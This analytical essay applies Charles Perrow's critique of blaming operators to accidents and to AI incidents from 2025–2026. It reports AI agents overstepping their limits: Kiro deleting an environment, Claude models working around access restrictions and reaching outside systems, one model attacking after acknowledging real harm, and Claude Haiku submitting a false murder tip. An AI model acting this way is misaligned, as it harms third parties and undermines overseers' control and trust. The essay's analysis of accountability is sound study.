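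This objection weakens Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable more than it weakens his critique of blame. If a better connector would have prevented a wiring error, blaming the operator looks even less adequate. Perrow's 1982 report recommended steps that operators could reverse and buffers to keep failures from spreading, so he thought better design could help. His remaining disagreement with Leveson is over whether such changes can make the most dangerous systems safe enough to keep. Dulac and colleagues concede that companies often choose tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. However the company later describes an accident, an executive who chose such a design for its efficiency took a calculated risk.

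Better design may also bring new problems. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the field's main remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) can worsen the problems they address. Perrow had described an example at sea, where more sophisticated navigation and collision-avoidance aids had not reduced accidents and mariners joked about "radar assisted collisions".

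### What remains of personal responsibility?

Explaining an operator's actions by the system may seem to leave nobody responsible. The 1967 wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a useful test of this concern, because the tanker's captain made mistakes that were visible without hindsight. According to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a British Petroleum agent had told the captain that if he missed high water at Milford Haven in Wales, he would have to wait five days for another suitable tide. He also needed to arrive four hours early to move oil between tanks, which would reduce the ship's draft by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands, a cluster of 48 islets with a long history of wrecks.

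The standard navigation guide called the passage "perfectly simple" for a ship that checked its position frequently. But fishing boats kept the captain from making his last turn when he wanted to, and he was going at full speed. Six minutes later he found he had overshot the channel and ordered a hard left. Nothing happened when the helmsman turned the wheel, because the captain had forgotten to take the steering off automatic. By the time he switched it over, it was too late to avoid the rocks, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

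Schedule pressure makes the shortcut understandable, and Perrow thought it had clearly contributed. But it did not force the captain to keep going at full speed after he saw the boats. Perrow admitted that "we simply don't know why he did various things".

Safety specialists have tried to draw such distinctions with the idea of a *just culture*. An organization with a just culture does not punish honest mistakes, so that people will report them, but it does punish recklessness, meaning the conscious disregard of a serious and unjustified risk. Many versions add a middle category for people who drift into risky shortcuts, and recommend coaching them. By this standard, forgetting the steering switch was an honest mistake, caused partly by a wheel that could turn without effect. Keeping full speed near the rocks was worse, but whether it was reckless depends on how dangerous the captain thought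 it was.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, puts much less weight on sorting individuals. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), he calls error a symptom of deeper trouble in a system and says an investigation should start with the error rather than end there. He describes a VIP jet that pitched violently during descent, killing seven passengers who were not strapped in. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had treated a warning light as a false alarm and left the seatbelt sign off. But the light had been on for four months, and no manual included instructions for responding to it. Dekker also gives a reason for blame that does not depend on owners' interests. Operators are proud of their responsibility and tend to believe they have the power to match it, so they often blame one another, as do investigators who used to be operators.

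Dekker's position can rule out negligence in advance. He tells investigators that if their explanation still relies on someone's negligence or complacency, "you can safely bet that you are not there yet". Investigators who follow this advice will keep looking until they find an organizational cause, much as the investigators Perrow described kept looking until they found an unheeded warning. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, who support the systems approach in medicine, made a more practical objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They argued that once a hospital has made a proven precaution such as hand-washing easy to follow, it should penalize staff who habitually ignore it.

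Dekker replies to schemes of this kind that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. A manager who wants to protect the company can call a common shortcut reckless, which brings back the political use of operator error that Perrow described. American aviation found a partial answer in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration had offered pilots and controllers a supposedly nonpunitive way to report their mistakes, but they did not support it. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing situation. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about that situation through its internal reporting program. The FAA tried again, but let NASA supervise the program and an outside contractor run it, with immunity except in extreme cases. The program soon received more than 4,000 reports a year, and Perrow was struck by how readily people admitted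 their own mistakes in them.

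## When an AI system does harm, is the user, the model or the company to blame?

The operators Perrow studied ran machines that other people had designed. Automation now does much of that work, and the operator often only watches and steps in when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this position makes people easy to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

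Elish's first case is Three Mile Island. She cites Perrow on normal accidents, tight coupling and a management climate that treated regulations as empty formalities. She also notes that less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

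Her use of the case has two weaknesses. First, she quotes the President's Commission as writing that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, and reads this as emphasizing people over equipment. But the Commission explained in the same overview that its "people-related" problems included the organizations that built, ran and regulated the plant. Second, she writes that the operators lacked the information or authority to correct the problem. They did lack information, but they had the authority to cut back the emergency injection, and doing so caused most of the damage. So they fit her definition only if having control includes understanding what the controls will do.

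The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows more clearly how automation can contribute to an accident. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so lowering the nose, which was the correct response, set the warning off again.

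Elish traces the blame placed on pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. This resembles Perrow's residual category of operator error, except that the certification rules exclude the equipment before any accident happens.

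She does not think that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The public didn't hear about the accidents until nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. By contrast, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, because she had been looking at her phone.

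Elish applies Perrow's work to automation, and Matthijs Maas used Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). But Perrow died in 2019, so applying his critique of blame to the AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 means extrapolating from what he wrote about ships, aircraft and power plants.

### Amazon blames an engineer

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI agent for programming, resolve a problem without their intervention. (An AI agent is an AI model that can use software tools to take actions as well as produce text.) TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarizes that report. Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create" the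 environment it was working in, according to the newspaper's account as cited in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief and extremely limited. Only the service customers use to track their cloud spending had failed, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

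The two accounts are compatible. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* explains that a significant change normally needed approval from several people. Kiro could skip these approvals because it inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which were broader than intended. If this is right, Kiro chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it. Amazon and its critics disagree about which to call the cause.

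"User error" is a strange name for the incident, because Amazon's own account attributes it largely to the controls around the user. The permissions were wrong before Kiro did anything, and the person who set them may not have been the engineer using the tool. Like the closed valves at Three Mile Island, the wrong setting was an error that someone could have found without knowing the outcome. But if one wrong setting can remove the need for several approvals, the company also has a design problem.

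Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the error but didn't. Neither point settles whether AI mattered, because that depends on how often people and AI agents would each make the error. Suppose engineers with these excessive permissions would delete the environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an AI agent would do so in one out of 100. The same misconfiguration would then be 100 times as dangerous with the agent. If the two rates were equal, Amazon would be right to call the involvement of AI a coincidence, but its reply gave no rates.

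One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but that judgment came afterwards and may reflect hindsight. A written warning from before December would be much better evidence. Amazon has a stake in who gets blamed, because it sells Kiro and reportedly steered its own engineers toward it over rival tools. That is a reason to check Amazon's explanation, though it does not make the explanation false.

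A similar dispute followed within weeks over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company blamed a user error by an engineering team and the design of its own systems, which had let the error spread further than it should have. According to press reports, an internal document on the incidents had mentioned AI, but someone removed the mention. This looks like an attempt to protect the technology, but the first draft may also have been wrong. An outsider would need the evidence behind both versions to tell which.

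### OpenAI blames a user

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his death and that OpenAI had rushed out the model behind it after too little safety testing. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied this and argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

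The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. Both sides' accounts are allegations in a lawsuit, not court findings.

A company that blames a consumer for "misuse" expects more of that person than one that blames a control-room worker for "operator error", because the worker has training, a supervisor and written procedures, while the consumer has only terms of use, which many people never read. Perrow's point about procedures also applies to these terms. If many teenagers use a chatbot without a parent's consent, a company that looks for a breach after a tragedy will often find one, but the breach explains little about why one particular conversation went wrong.

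"Unforeseeable" is the hardest part of the defence to sustain. American product law generally expects a manufacturer to guard against misuse it can foresee. OpenAI had written a rule about self-harm and built responses for users in distress, so it had evidently foreseen such users. Both existed before the death, so this inference doesn't rely on hindsight. But it doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate or caused the death.

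The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards were working, but also that the conversations continued even though the system kept detecting danger. In August 2025, after the death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This doesn't by itself show that the company knew beforehand. If it did, the family's case would resemble the case against Babcock & Wilcox, whose own engineer had warned that operators lacked essential information.

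### Anthropic blames its model, and partly itself

Anthropic had no customer to blame for most of the unintended actions by its Claude models that it described in October 2026, because the company was testing the models or its own staff were using them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories. Models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified every government agency involved.

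In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form stating that it might have information about a case, though it had none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the message mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

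Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors in its report to Claude's "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, because no restriction prevented it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

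A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic also thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it could not rely on perfect instructions.

That second point is a good reason not to blame the instructions alone. A person told to try random websites would not need a separate rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, and might well regard doing so as destructive. But Anthropic had given a model access to the live internet and told it to act on pages that nobody had chosen. The police criticized the company, not the model, for taking two months to detect and report the tip. They called the delay "unacceptable", and only the company could have shortened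 it.

### Checking the runs where nothing went wrong

The investigators Perrow wrote about had no record of most of the occasions when an operator departed from procedure and nothing went wrong, but an AI company can record everything its agents do in its tests. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search had flagged. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as severe.

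Records on this scale could provide a comparison that accident files lack, such as how often a model fills in forms without causing harm. The October report did not use them this way. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which the behaviors appeared. Readers therefore can't tell whether the false tip was a rare event or a common behavior that happened to reach a police website once.

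The September assessment also includes a rare test of whether an agent's surroundings explain its behavior. In all four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". On that reading, the false information resembles the valve light at Three Mile Island, which led the crew to act sensibly on a mistaken understanding of the plant.

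The company then edited the record of one incident to strengthen the signs that the target was real. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. So the misconfiguration explains how the model could reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain the attacks. Nobody could run a similar test on Three Mile Island by repeating the morning with an accurate valve light. Still, Anthropic's test used only one transcript, and the model may still have suspected an exercise. Anthropic called the actions in the four incidents misaligned but narrow, because the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task.

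### Is model error a kind of design error?

The comparison between a model and a human operator fails because a company makes the model. Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, but it did not make the people who ran it. An AI company trains its model, and in its own tests it also writes the instructions and decides what the model can access. A company that blames the model is therefore blaming its own product, and a finding of "model error", even if it is accurate, is a finding about design.

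The label can still narrow an inquiry. Perrow thought owners liked to present an accident as a single fault that they could fix, and a flaw in a model's training fits that description. Blaming that flaw draws attention away from the managers who decided to test on live websites. Anthropic said it was changing its training, much as a utility retrains its operators. But it also changed the conditions of the work, as Perrow would have wanted, by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

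Companies may also have reasons to emphasize a model's part in an incident. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) describes two readings of the recent break-ins. Either the companies' network security and testing were careless, or their models are close to escaping control. Sam thinks the leading companies broadly favor the second reading, which is alarming for a manufacturer to say about its product but arguably less embarrassing than admitting carelessness. Both can be partly true, and Anthropic's own evidence gives some support to each. A misconfiguration let the models out, and at least one kept attacking when the pretence of a simulation weakened.

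Blaming the model is also inadequate, because a model can't pay damages or lose its license. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, including that somebody else was partly at fault. Companies that can no longer blame the model in court have more reason to blame the user.

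Sometimes the user is to blame. Perrow was writing about operators who wanted to keep the plant or ship safe, and nearly all of his critique depends on that. A person who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network intends the harm, unlike an operator who misreads a confusing display. The company may have separately failed by making the break-in too easy, but that does not make the attack a mistake the system forced on the user.

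Some of a model's errors can be identified without hindsight. Claude was wrong to work around a restriction on data even if no harm followed, because the restriction was there before the model acted. The false tip is less clearly an error, since the written instructions left room for it. Kiro's case is less clear still, because deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes a reasonable repair. To call Kiro's action an error without relying on the 13 hours that followed, an investigator would have to show what Kiro could have known about the service that depended on the environment.
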